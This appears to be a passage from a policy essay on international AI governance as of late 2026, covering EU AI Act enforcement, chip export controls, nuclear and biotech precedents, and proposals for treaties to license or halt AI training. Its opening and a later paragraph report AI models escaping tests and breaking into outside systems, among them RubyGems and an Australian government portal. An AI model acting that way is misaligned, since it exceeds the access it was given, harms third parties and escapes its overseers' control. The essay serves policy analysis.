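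In accidents this year, models under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into outside organisations' systems. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the New Indian Express article, a Commission spokesman told AFP that the AI Act applies from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. But four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, say that current rules do not apply to research, testing or development.

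The members of parliament have the more natural reading of the exemption, but the Commission's is defensible when a test has real victims in Europe. The Commission has not yet shown that it can enforce its reading. Soares reports that the Commission admitted OpenAI had failed to file a required report on a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told her that a company could also respond to a market ban by saying it had shut down the model and was using a different one.

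The government of the country where a model is developed can block regulators in the markets where it is sold. The New Indian Express reports that the EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of US export orders, and that an EU official admitted it could happen again. Although the EU can forbid a company to sell a model in Europe, it cannot examine one that the US government will not let foreigners use.

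### The predictions of 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung wrote before ChatGPT existed and two years before the EU adopted the Act. The table compares some of their predictions with events up to December 2026.

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| Companies will apply European rules for "high-risk" products, such as medical devices, in other countries | Too early to tell, since the EU postponed those rules to December 2027 and August 2028 |
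| Developers of large general models may build in European requirements by default | Partly right, though some had similar policies already |
| US states, notably California, may borrow from the EU | California has similar duties, but their origin is unclear |
| Congress is much less likely to do so | Right so far |
| China is more likely to copy the EU than the US is | Little sign of it in rules for frontier models |
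| A "Washington effect" is unlikely | Right about statutes, wrong about export controls |

The best evidence of a de facto effect is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary way to comply with the Act. The European Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed it, including OpenAI and Anthropic, though Meta refused in 2025. Signatories promise to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life and to go ahead with development only if those risks are acceptable. A company cannot easily limit these commitments to Europe, because it trains one model for all its markets.

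It is less clear how much the Code changed. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety policies with danger thresholds in 2023, well before the EU finished the Code in 2025. The Code probably turned the leading developers' existing practices into commitments that a regulator can check, and spread them to slower companies. That is useful, but the leading developers' commitments are weak evidence of European power because those companies had already adopted the practices.

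California's SB 53 resembles the Code in its use of safety frameworks and incident reports. But California set its compute threshold ten times higher than the EU's and explicitly covered internal use, which the Act does not. The clearest copying in AI law is within the United States. New York followed California closely, and the federal FRONTIER Act uses the same casualty and damage figures as California, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Siegmann and Anderljung had raised the possibility of such a "California effect" on federal law.

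China issued its rules for chatbots in 2023, before the EU had finished its own. China's proposed export list has a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in President Biden's 2023 executive order and California's law. The match may be a coincidence, since 10²⁶ is a round number, but it suggests that Chinese officials were reading American rules rather than European ones.

EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) finds the EU's product-safety approach in the laws of South Korea and Vietnam and in proposals from Canada and Brazil. Siegmann and Anderljung expected countries like these to imitate the EU because they trade with Europe and are smaller than the United States or China. But the EU may not have caused the resemblance, since product safety is a familiar way to regulate any new technology.

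Siegmann and Anderljung doubted there would be a Washington effect because they expected the United States to have looser product rules than the EU, and it does. Their framework barely covered governments that control an input. In June 2026, a letter from the US government caused customers in every country to lose access to two models, which nothing in the EU's AI Act has done.

### Controlling what others need

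Farrell and Newman (2019) explain this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence*. Networks such as international banking tend to grow around a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut others off, if its own law lets officials do so and the others have no good substitute. In 2012, for example, the banking network SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under pressure from the EU and the United States.

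A state that controls an input can influence other governments by threatening to restrict supplies to foreign companies that do not follow its rules. Those companies' governments can then adopt similar rules, which keeps the supplies coming and lets them decide again who may buy from their companies.

Chipmaking equipment is the best example in AI of one state's rules changing what other governments do. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and the machines' light sources come from San Diego. Japan makes other essential equipment. When the United States restricted sales to China in October 2022, American manufacturers complained that Dutch and Japanese competitors would take their orders. The three governments reached an agreement in January 2023 but did not publish it. Japan restricted exports of 23 types of equipment from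 July 2023, and the Netherlands required export licences for ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines from September.

American pressure was plainly one cause of the controls. American officials had lobbied both governments for months, and the controls followed the talks. Both governments' own worries about advanced weapons also contributed. The Dutch trade minister had said that she would not copy the American measures exactly, and the Dutch list was narrower.

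In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over exports of two older models of ASML lithography machine because they contained American parts. In September 2024 the Dutch government began requiring its own export licences for the same machines, so ASML could apply to it instead of to the US government.

BIS also rewards governments that adopt similar controls, which can free their companies from some American licensing requirements. A September 2024 licence exception lets exporters ship certain quantum computing and chipmaking items without an individual licence to countries with equivalent controls. The December 2024 equipment rule likewise exempted goods exported from the Netherlands and Japan.

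The MATCH Act, now attached to the US defence bill, would compel allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Korea Times. That would replace much of this bargaining. The administration has given technical comments on the bill but has not endorsed it. Congress cannot change Dutch law, so the act would have to work through something American law can reach, such as the American parts and software in a Dutch machine. This might close gaps quickly, but it would also give ASML a reason to find suppliers outside the United States, as satellite makers did after 1999.

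### Malaysia and Taiwan

The evidence for American influence is weaker in Southeast Asia. In July 2025 Malaysia began to require permits for the export and transit of American AI chips, ten days after press reports that the United States planned to restrict chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. The timing makes American pressure the most likely explanation, although Malaysia said the measure closed a gap in its own controls.

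In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their use of electricity. The Vanguard USA dates the announcement to the week before BIS published its rule on remote access, so the published rule cannot have been the cause. But the press had been reporting the plan for the rule since the summer. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* described it as aimed at Thailand and Singapore, and a Malaysian official could easily have guessed that Malaysia would be next. The duty to report electricity use suggests a domestic motive as well, since data centres strain the power supply. American pressure is a likely but unproven cause.

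Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwanese authorities detained an Nvidia employee in July on suspicion of falsifying documents and later indicted nine people over servers smuggled to China. Taiwan has an obvious reason of its own to keep advanced chips from China's military, though it may also have wanted to please the United States, which supplies its weapons. Without evidence of an American request, these cases should not count as examples of American influence.

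BIS has now made its pressure explicit. According to The Vanguard USA, the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule, and could restrict imports or add names to the Entity List in response. If Malaysia or Thailand tightens its controls in 2027, the case that the United States caused the change will be much stronger than it was for the disclosure rule.

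### Prosecuting foreign companies

A state can also enforce its own law against another country's companies in the hope that their own government will take over enforcement. The best statistical evidence on this comes from foreign bribery. In 1977 the United States became the first country to forbid companies to bribe foreign officials. Most other wealthy countries passed such laws only after a 1997 treaty, and many then failed to enforce them. American prosecutors used their power to charge foreign companies that listed shares in New York or did part of the bribery on American soil. Washington Monthly's *The International Consequences of US Anti-Bribery Law* (2012) finds only one American company, KBR, among the ten with the largest settlements.

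*The Long Arm of the Law* (Kaczmarek and Newman, 2011) examined whether these cases led other governments to act. It tracked the treaty's original signatories from 1998 to 2008, recording when each country first enforced its own law and whether American prosecutors had already pursued one of its companies. After an American case, a country's odds of bringing its own first case were about 20 times higher, allowing for other differences between countries. Germany and Britain, for example, began to enforce their laws after American authorities opened cases against Daimler and British Aerospace.

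Multiplying the odds by 20 multiplies the probability by less than 20. For example, it raises a country's chance of bringing its first case in a given year from 3% to 38%, which is about 13 times as high.

Acorn and Allen (2021), in *Transnational Legal Spillover*, repeated the test with official records for 29 countries up to 2018. In their results, an American case multiplied the odds of a first case by 4.5, which would raise the same 3% chance to 12%. The estimate is imprecise because only 18 countries in the data had a first case, and its standard error implies a range from about 1.4 to 15. They found no clear effect on later cases.

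Acorn and Allen then controlled for how much each country exports to corrupt places, because companies that sell there have more chances to pay bribes, which attracts both American and domestic prosecutors. With this control, the American cases no longer had a statistically significant effect even on the first prosecution. The later study deserves more weight because it has better data and deals with an obvious alternative explanation. American prosecutions may prompt a foreign government to prosecute once, but there is little evidence that they lead it to prosecute regularly.

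The bribery cases offer a discouraging lesson for AI. If the United States prosecutes a chip smuggler in Singapore, Singapore may bring a case of its own and then stop pursuing such cases. Foreign governments had also already promised by treaty to outlaw bribery and needed only to enforce their own laws, whereas AI has no comparable treaty.

### Setting an example

Governments sometimes adopt another country's rule without being pressured to. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared they might create a dangerous microbe. They paused certain experiments in 1974 and discussed the risks at a conference in Asilomar, California, the next year. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that required one of four levels of laboratory containment, depending on an experiment's risk. The guidelines prohibited a few kinds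 of experiment altogether, such as cloning the genes for certain potent toxins.

The guidelines were binding only on scientists with NIH funding, and no foreign government had to adopt them. Yet within a few years most countries with active laboratories had similar rules. West Germany and Japan based theirs largely on the American version, while others preferred a British system that appeared at about the same time.

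Conditions favoured adoption by other governments. Biologists in different countries knew each other and shared the worry, and many had themselves asked for restraint. NIH offered a finished document that ministries elsewhere could translate and use. Most laboratories could comply cheaply, and there was hardly any industry to object.

Looser rules spread in the same way. NIH relaxed its guidelines from 1979, as experience suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated, and other countries relaxed theirs. The new evidence was one good reason to do so, but by then companies also wanted to sell the products of genetic engineering, and Wright (1994) argues in *Molecular Politics* that governments' fear of falling behind foreign competitors helped to weaken the controls.

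The AI measures that governments have copied from each other have been inexpensive. Britain and the United States announced government institutes for testing AI models in November 2023, and Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea had set up their own within about a year. These institutes also do not slow developers down. Other governments would find it much harder to copy a licensing requirement for training runs, even one set by the United States, because a country without the requirement might attract developers who wanted to avoid it.

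### Competition, retaliation and going it alone

Competition influences governments through their fear of losing business. When one government loosens a rule, companies elsewhere complain that they are at a disadvantage, and their own government loosens its rule too. This happens most easily when companies can move the activity to another country, or when officials believe that they can.

The EU's recent record fits this pattern. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposal on liability for harm caused by AI, in the same week that Vice President J.D. Vance warned European leaders in Paris against excessive regulation. The Commission said it aimed to help European companies compete. Siegmann and Anderljung had expected the liability rules to be among those Europe exported. That November the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems,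 and the EU has since delayed them.

The effects of competition and American pressure on these decisions are hard to separate. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes the EU as a distant third in AI and keen to catch up, which would be reason enough to loosen the rules. AP also notes that European antitrust fines on American technology companies have irked President Trump. If the Commission drops a case against an American developer to avoid a trade dispute, the public may never learn of it. The delay did not change the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, so Europe has so far loosened its rules more for ordinary products than for frontier developers.

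Retaliation is easier to see than other responses. On July 3, 2023, three days after the Netherlands published its equipment controls, China announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and military electronics. China cited national security, but the timing strongly suggested retaliation. A retaliating government usually chooses controls that will hurt the other country rather than ones that share the original rule's safety purpose, so retaliation can multiply export controls without making research safer.

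Governments that cannot retaliate may try to become independent. Many now have "sovereign AI" programmes, which pay for data centres, chips or models under national control. AP reports record investment in AI infrastructure inside the EU, which wants to depend less on Washington and Beijing. Governments have other motives for these programmes, including jobs and prestige, and most of the programmes began before 2026. But the June order provided a strong argument for them, because a company in Denmark lost its AI model over a dispute it had no part in.

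Such programmes could slowly erode the host state's power. In the rough model used earlier, a dominant host that halved its own research cut the world total by 24.5%. If sovereign AI programmes reduced the host's share of the world's research from 70% to 60%, and raised leakage from 30% to 50% by giving the work more places to go, the same law would cut the total by only 15%. Most countries are a long way from this and still have to buy their chips from Nvidia. While they do, the United States can make them follow its rules, but each time it does so it gives them more reason to find another supplier.

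## From national rules to international norms and agreements

Governments have less reason to escape a rule they helped write. An international agreement could therefore last longer than rules the United States enforces by threatening to withhold chips, and it could cover developers beyond any single state's reach. But a state that wants an agreement must choose whether to restrict its own developers first and ask others to follow, or to wait and offer restrictions in exchange for similar ones from its rivals.

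### Regulate first or bargain first

The Cold War offers an example of each approach. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking for anything in return. Less than three years later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a convention banning them. But the convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing.

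In 1979 NATO announced that it would put new American missiles in Western Europe unless the Soviet Union accepted limits on its own missiles. Deployment began in 1983. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles and to let inspectors from each country visit the other's sites.

People who want states to regulate at home before seeking international agreements argue that doing so makes a state credible. If the US government asked China to license training runs without requiring licenses at home, Chinese officials would conclude that the US only wanted to keep its lead. Domestic rules also create the means of verification, because a government can't show a rival how its chips are used if it doesn't know where they are.

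The case for negotiating before pausing is that other countries have no reason to offer anything in return for a concession already made. If American developers have stopped, China gains time to catch up whether or not it signs an agreement. On the earlier estimates, catching up would take China roughly 7 to 14 months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which favours a halt, expects an American pause alone to gain only about six months.

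Both governments fear being the only one to stop. The table gives invented scores for one of them, where higher is better.

| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| We stop | 4 | 0 |
| We continue | 3 | 2 |

If the chance that the rival stops is p, stopping is worth 4p on average and continuing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Stopping is the better choice only if p is above two-thirds. If inspectors would expose a cheating rival early enough for us to resume, so that stopping alone scores 1 instead of 0, the threshold falls to one-half. Even imperfect verification therefore reduces how much trust an agreement needs.

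The result changes if a government thinks winning alone is the best outcome. With a 5 in place of the 3, continuing is better whatever the rival does, and only a penalty for continuing would change that. Trump seems to hold this view. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that after meeting Xi in November, he repeated that whoever wins AI wins. But he also said that both leaders wanted moderate safety regulations.

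A state can adopt some restrictions immediately and hold others for negotiation. Reporting duties, better security and a register of chips delay developers little, and an agreement would need them anyway, so there is no good reason to hold them back. A cap on training, however, lets rivals catch up. Congress could pass such a cap but have it take effect only once inspectors confirmed that China had an equivalent one. The United States could then still offer the cap in exchange for China's, and the offer would be more believable than one made in a speech, since a later president could not withdraw it without Congress.

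### How nuclear suppliers tightened their terms

Most proposals for an AI agreement draw on the rules for nuclear trade, where American domestic law and an international suppliers' group developed side by side. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognised five nuclear-weapon states and required the other members to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A country outside the treaty could still buy a reactor if it let inspectors check that reactor, and it could keep them out of plants it had built itself.

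In 1974 India, which had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear explosive. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. Seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the next year. By 1978 the group, which became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, had 15 members and published common guidelines. Buyers had to accept inspection of what they bought, protect it from theft and promise not to use it for explosives. Suppliers agreed to show restraint in selling plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium.

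Congress went further on its own. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978 made American exports to countries without nuclear weapons conditional on inspection of all their nuclear facilities, including those they had built themselves. Buyers had about two years to comply. The act also required the president to renegotiate existing agreements on stricter terms.

Other suppliers were slow to adopt the stricter American condition. France and West Germany had resisted it in London. India refused it, and after a fight in Congress over another shipment of American fuel for its Tarapur power station, France took over the supply in 1982. European governments would not renegotiate their agreement with the United States, so American presidents renewed an exemption for them every year into the 1990s. The suppliers' group adopted the condition only in 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's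 secret weapons programme.

This is the best precedent for regulating first, since a condition in American law became the international rule. But that took 14 years and a scandal, and another supplier won some of the business in the meantime. A country that leads in AI by only months can't wait that long.

The analogy with AI also fails in several ways. The suppliers restricted other countries and kept their own weapons, whereas an agreement to stop dangerous AI research would have to bind the leading states themselves. Uranium's enrichment level indicates its likely use, since most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3 to 5% and weapons usually need about 90%, but identical chips can train dangerous and harmless models. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb also does not shrink, while the compute needed to train an AI model to a given level of performance falls at least threefold a year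 by most estimates. The IAEA's benchmark for a bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. If that amount fell threefold a year, it would be about 100 grams after five years.

In one respect AI is easier to control, because so few companies make the chips and the equipment behind them.

### Belfield's plan for certified countries

Belfield proposes starting with national licensing and adding international layers over years or decades. Governments would first require developers to announce large training runs, then to submit risk assessments, and eventually to get approval. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would turn the national rules into common standards and check that countries followed them. Finally, a "Secure Chips Agreement" would forbid members to export large quantities of the best chips to any country without a certified regime. Article III of the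 NPT similarly makes nuclear exports depend on inspections.

The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea must join first because they make the chips and their key inputs. Belfield would like an agency that included China but thinks one made up of American allies is more likely. China objects to the chip controls, and the allies fear espionage.

The agency would monitor large projects rather than ideas. It would begin by comparing what companies publish with what they promised. Later it could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip running an undeclared training job would not respond in time, and the agency would learn nothing about the content of the work. Governments could also test models during training, and inspectors might eventually visit the largest sites. A registry would record every chip transfer, and chips would have to respond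 to a timed signal so that smuggled ones could be found. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of under five milliseconds shows that the chip is less than 500 kilometres away.

Belfield's agency would promote AI research and share its benefits, as the IAEA does for nuclear power. Small experiments would remain unrestricted, so the plan does little about a laboratory that discovers a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model.

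A company that broke the rules would have its training run halted and could lose access to new chips. A country that fell out of compliance could not import the best chips until it complied again. Belfield expects losing access to new chips to hurt because stockpiled chips become outdated within a few years.

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" argue that governments do not agree on the danger, that software is intangible and that the IAEA has failed. Belfield answers that government testing will supply evidence of the danger, that training runs are physical even though the finished model is not, and that most assessments judge the IAEA a success. A complaint about fairness is harder to answer. The plan would divide the world into countries that may build frontier AI and countries that may not, as the NPT did with nuclear weapons. Belfield accepts that big buyers such as Saudi Arabia could resent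 this.

The 2024 plan also assumed that the United States would build its own regime first. As of December 2026, no federal law requires approval for a training run, so the United States, which controls most of the chips, might not qualify for certification. Its allies would then have to exempt it or give up the principle.

### MIRI's draft agreement to halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants no one to build superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, which it thinks could take decades. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted a moratorium based partly on the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. MIRI's proposed agreement of November 2025 is much more detailed and covers research as well as training.

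The United States and China would have to join the agreement first. They would be the only initial members of an Executive Council, which would act by consensus. Each could veto decisions by the technical body that runs the system. MIRI expects most other countries to follow, because only members could buy AI chips. If they did not, it thinks the next competitor would catch up in a couple of years.

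The draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. GPT-4 took about 20 times as many in 2023, so nobody could legally train an equivalent model in the same way. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Developers could continue to run existing models but could not use more than 10²³ operations to train them further.

Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors would work there continuously, using cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared work. A cluster at that limit, running at 40% of its peak speed, does about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, it would take 18 days to reach the monitored range and five years to reach the prohibited one, so the limit would work well with today's methods.

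But if training became three times as efficient each year, after five years the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in about a week. MIRI would therefore restrict research on algorithms. Members could not fund, teach, publish or host prohibited research. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to interview them and to protect whistleblowers. Monitored training runs could use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had done prohibited research. In an urgent case, the head of the technical body could immediately widen the restrictions for 30 days.

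A violator would first face diplomatic pressure, sanctions, visa bans and the loss of chip supplies. If those failed, members could act to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. The draft commits members to a dispute process to avoid unnecessary action of this kind. However, a threat against a data centre in a nuclear-armed state could still start a war, which the agreement is meant to make less likely.

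The council is also a weak point. It approves challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspected site, and the article that creates it requires consensus for such decisions. Read literally, the article would let China or the United States block an inspection on its own territory. Each could still monitor the other with satellites and spies, and rely on the permanent inspectors at declared sites.

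MIRI itself lists several drawbacks of its proposal, including lost benefits, the loss of the American lead and some risk of authoritarian abuse. It replies to people who fear a surveillance state that superintelligence in the hands of a few company leaders would concentrate power far more. That reply persuades only those who think superintelligence is near. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds a similar gap in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book behind the proposal. The book argues at length that superintelligence would be catastrophic, but it argues much less fully that a treaty is the best remedy or that governments need one now.

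Events have also weakened the design. MIRI focused on controls on training because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to advance AI research much just by running. It warned that models able to do so would also require controls on everyday use, which are far more intrusive. By Amodei's account, AI now does much more of that research, so an agreement signed today would probably need those controls too.

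### Where diplomacy stood on December 5, 2026

Nothing under negotiation resembles either design. At the Paris summit of February 2025, a statement by about 60 signatories, including China, France and India, called for open, safe and trustworthy AI. TRT World's *US puts Europe, China on notice over excessive AI regulation* reports that the United States and Britain refused to sign. The United States gave no clear reason, while Britain complained that the text did not deal seriously enough with national security, according to NBC Los Angeles' *U.S. and Britain snub international AI accord in Paris*.

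A year later, in New Delhi, the United States did join the summit's declaration, which relied on voluntary commitments. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said there that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. Trump repeated the point in Shenzhen in November, opposing "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

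On November 9 President Macron gathered about 50 leaders, researchers and executives by video for the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists the signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands; ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral; and four research and civil society groups. They promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models, clearer responsibility for developers, and a system for sharing early warnings. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies also agreed to allow some independent testing and to shut down systems that go wrong.

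The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the leaders of Britain and Japan took part in the call, but none of their countries signed, and the European Union had no official representative, according to the newspaper Al Bayan. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement sets no timetable or penalties. Britain plans to raise the subject at the G20 when it holds the presidency in 2027.

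On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks, backed by independent oversight, within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His term ends on December 31, so his successor will have to pursue the framework. The UN General Assembly could adopt one over American objections, but its resolutions do not bind governments.

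The United States and China have made more progress with each other than either has made in larger groups. They held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said in November he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release. In an opinion article for the Chinese outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri wants them to later discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. The governments scheduled the next round for November 27, according to United Daily News.

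An incident channel could prevent a serious misunderstanding. If an American company's agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, as OpenAI's agents did with an Australian government portal, Washington would need a fast way to tell Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. But the public statements do not specify what counts as an incident or who answers the call, questions an investor raises in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The military hotline has a discouraging record. China suspended it in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and the two sides have used it little since restoring it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

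At their meeting in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump and Xi also agreed that humans must take part in any military decision that AI makes, according to Bessent. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this. Neither government has explained how it would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, a trade dispute could interrupt it. The American rule on remote access to chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. China called the restrictions "economic coercion", according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami this month. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the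 foreseeable future".

### What happens when the leading state stays out

Other treaties suggest that a great power's absence matters most when it holds what the other countries want to limit. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, but more than 150 other countries did. Many of them had mines, and together they destroyed more than 50 million. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has dozens of members, but none of them has nuclear weapons, and the treaty has not removed any warheads.

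Frontier AI is closer to the nuclear case. If Canada, France and Norway agreed to cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations, the cap would bind Mistral and Cohere but not the American and Chinese developers that lead the field.

A leading state can also support a norm without ratifying the treaty that sets it out. The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, and the treaty never came into force. But the United States had stopped testing in 1992, and in the 25 years after the treaty opened for signature only India, Pakistan and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon. The conduct of the strongest states mattered more than ratification, and a worldwide network of sensors made tests hard to hide.

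Norms about testing and disclosure can therefore spread even if the US government doesn't sign them, because companies can adopt them directly. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call although their government did not. They can still keep their promises only if that government allows it, since American export orders made the EU wait months to test Mythos. If the minimum standards due under the White House Accord let companies report test results in a form that the Paris Call's members also accept, American developers could follow much of the norm while their government continued to reject it.
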